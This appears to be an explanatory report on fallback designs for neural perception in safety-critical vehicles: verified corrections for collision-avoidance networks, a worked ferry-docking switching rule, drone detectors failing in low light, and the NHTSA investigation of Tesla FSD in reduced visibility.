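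The engineers therefore run the network on every entry in the table and store the table's advice wherever the network's differs. In flight, the software checks these stored corrections first and uses the network only if the situation isn't listed. For horizontal advice, the network matched the table on 99.65% of entries, and the network and corrections together took up 4.76 MiB. For vertical advice, it matched on 97.77%, and the total was 222.83 MiB.

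The combined system agrees with the original table on every entry. Real situations fall between the entries, so the software rounds each one to the nearest entry. The guarantee doesn't cover the effect of that rounding. Christensen and colleagues used simplified open-source versions of the collision-avoidance systems and expect a full-scale safety net to be considerably larger.

The method can't protect a camera-based detector. A computer can check the horizontal system's 2 million or so entries one by one, but even an 8 × 16 pixel image with 256 grey levels has more than 10^308 possible versions, and no table lists the right answer for each. A safety net could process a camera system's output, but it can't give advice about an aircraft the camera missed.

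### A switching rule for docking

When the failure rates of both methods have been measured, simple arithmetic gives the switching point. The numbers in this example are invented. A small automated ferry has to locate its berth. Satellite navigation and the berth's charted position give the distance without the cameras, but not accurately enough for docking. For the final approach, the ferry can use either a neural network that recognizes the quay or a simple program that looks for two painted markers. A method fails if its estimate of the berth's position is missing or too inaccurate to use.

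Tests put an upper bound on the network's failure rate of 2% at 30 metres, rising in a straight line to 20% at 80 metres. The bound for the simple program is 8% at every distance in that range. For the network:

failure bound = 2% + 0.36% × (distance in metres − 30)

This reaches 8% at 30 + 6 ÷ 0.36 = 46.7 metres.

| Distance | Network | Simple program | Method to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 20% | 8% | simple program |
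| 60 m | 12.8% | 8% | simple program |
| 46.7 m | 8% | 8% | either |
| 40 m | 5.6% | 8% | network |
| 30 m | 2% | 8% | network |

With a switch at 46.7 metres, the failure bound never exceeds 8%. Both columns have to be upper bounds with the same confidence, because comparing a bound for the network with an average for the simple program would unfairly favour the simple program. The rule doesn't cover the last 30 metres, because nobody tested the network there. Extending the line would give a failure rate of zero at 24 metres and negative rates closer in, so the engineers need new tests at short range.

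With a single switching point, the software can flip back and forth between methods when the ferry is near that point. Suppose the ferry waits there for another boat to leave, and its distance readings have random errors. Each reading is equally likely to fall on either side of the point, so at ten readings a second the software would change methods about five times a second. If the two methods give slightly different positions for the berth, the ferry would jerk at each change.

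The remedy is two switching points with a gap between them. The ferry changes to the network when the distance falls below 44 metres and changes back only when it rises above 50. If the ferry waits at 47 metres, a reading must be off by 3 metres, or three standard deviations, to trigger a change. This happens about once in 740 readings, or every 74 seconds. The drawback is a slightly higher failure bound in the gap, up to 9.2% if the ferry drifts back to 50 metres while using the network. If 8% is a strict limit, the engineers can put the whole gap on the near side, with switching points at 40 and 46 metres.

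### When fog disables both methods

Suppose fog comes in while the ferry is 40 metres from its berth. The network finds nothing in 60% of images and the simple program finds nothing in 70%. Because the rule depends only on distance, it still selects the network. Adding the foggy failure rates to the rule wouldn't be enough, since a rule that only compares two methods always picks one of them, however bad both are.

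The rule also needs an absolute limit. For example, if neither method has a failure bound below 10% in the current conditions, the ferry should stop, hold its position by satellite navigation and call its operator. The ferry also needs a way to detect the fog, such as a visibility sensor.

The berth can serve as a test. The software can't detect that it has missed a pedestrian, but it can check whether its results include the berth, which its chart shows 40 metres ahead. Suppose the ferry stops whenever the current method finds nothing in at least four of the last ten images. In clear air, where the method finds nothing in at most 8% of images, this would happen in no more than 0.6% of ten-image runs. In the fog, it would happen in about 95% of them. Both figures assume that misses are independent, but real misses tend to cluster. Landing systems can use a mapped runway in the same way. The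 test covers only visibility in the direction of the berth, so it is a poor guide to whether the software would detect a swimmer off to one side.

### Handing over to an operator

A person is a natural fallback for a search drone, because an operator is already watching the video. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, show how this can fail. They took two sets of aerial search images and simulated nine conditions found in disasters, such as smoke, glare on floodwater and low light. They then tested three detectors of different designs, each with the decision threshold that worked best on clear images. These are the recall figures for low light on one of the sets, SARD, which has 1,097 people in its test images:

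| Detector | Original images | 33% of the light | 13% of the light | 4.5% of the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 87.9% | 41.9% | 7.7% | 0% |
| RT-DETR | 88.8% | 26.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| YOLOv11 | 89.1% | 18.4% | 0.7% | 0% |

At 4.5% of the original light, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare to dim dusk, all three detectors also missed everyone in the second set, HERIDAL. Lowering the threshold wouldn't have helped, because average precision, which covers all thresholds, was 0.01 or less. At a third of the light, RT-DETR found nobody in the HERIDAL images while Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people, so some of the earlier losses came from the detectors rather than the camera.

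The simulation darkens a finished daylight photograph, so a camera that lengthens its exposure at dusk should reach this point later. But the one test on real night images had a similar result, with YOLOv11 finding 2 of 759 people. Those images show lit city streets instead of wilderness, so the change of scene may explain part of that failure.

A human fallback works much better against false alarms than against misses. In poor conditions, detectors mostly miss people altogether instead of drawing boxes in the wrong place. This gives the operator no warning, because a frame without boxes looks the same whether the ground is empty or the detector has missed someone. Severe glare on water, by contrast, raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655, which an operator would soon notice.

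Retraining on darkened images raised recall at 4.5% of the light from zero to between 6% and 19%, but on the real night images YOLOv11 still found only 4 of the 759 people. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend measuring the ambient light during the flight, telling operators in which conditions the detector fails, and using thermal cameras at night. The search map could also use the same light readings to mark ground that the drone covered in the dark as unsearched.

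A running estimate of the detector's recall would also help. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) trained a small second network to estimate a person detector's current performance from a single unlabelled image. They ran the detector on labelled photographs with 17 kinds of artificial degradation, measured its recall and precision for each kind, and trained the second network to predict these results from the detector's internal values. A system could use such an estimate to show a warning like "expected recall 10%" next to a frame in which the detector found no one.

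On test images, the predicted curve of precision against recall was off by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.128 for a guess based on the average of all conditions. Pooling 32 images reduced the error only to 0.044. The prediction isn't accurate enough to confirm a recall of 95%, but it could reveal a large drop in performance. Becker and colleagues tested only artificial degradations, mostly of kinds that the second network had trained on, so its accuracy on a real night flight is unknown. The network estimates recall for the conditions as a whole, which doesn't show whether the detector has missed someone in a given frame.

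### Tesla's software in reduced visibility

An open investigation in the United States centres on the same problem. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car while the human driver supervises and acts as the fallback. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and as part of that change added a system that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras.

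NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that this step typically precedes a recall and that the case covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In the document that opened the analysis, NHTSA (2026) says it will assess whether the system can detect the loss of visibility and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond".

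The agency has linked nine incidents to the problem, including one fatal crash, and is looking at six more. Just Auto reports that in several of them, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine if the cars had been running it.

A rough calculation shows how early such a warning has to come. Suppose a driver needs three seconds to look up and start braking. At 110 km/h the car travels 92 metres in that time and another 67 metres while braking at 7 m/s², so it needs 159 metres to stop for a stationary vehicle. If fog hides everything beyond 100 metres, the driver has to take over, or the car has to slow down, before any obstacle comes into view, so reduced visibility has to trigger the alert.

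According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage, the investigation also covers a change Tesla made in 2024, when it turned the warning for degraded visibility from red to yellow and removed the sound. On 2 July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter contains 24 requests, according to the same report, including one about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had until 12 August to reply or face daily fines. As of early December 2026, NHTSA appears neither to have closed the investigation nor to have sought a recall.
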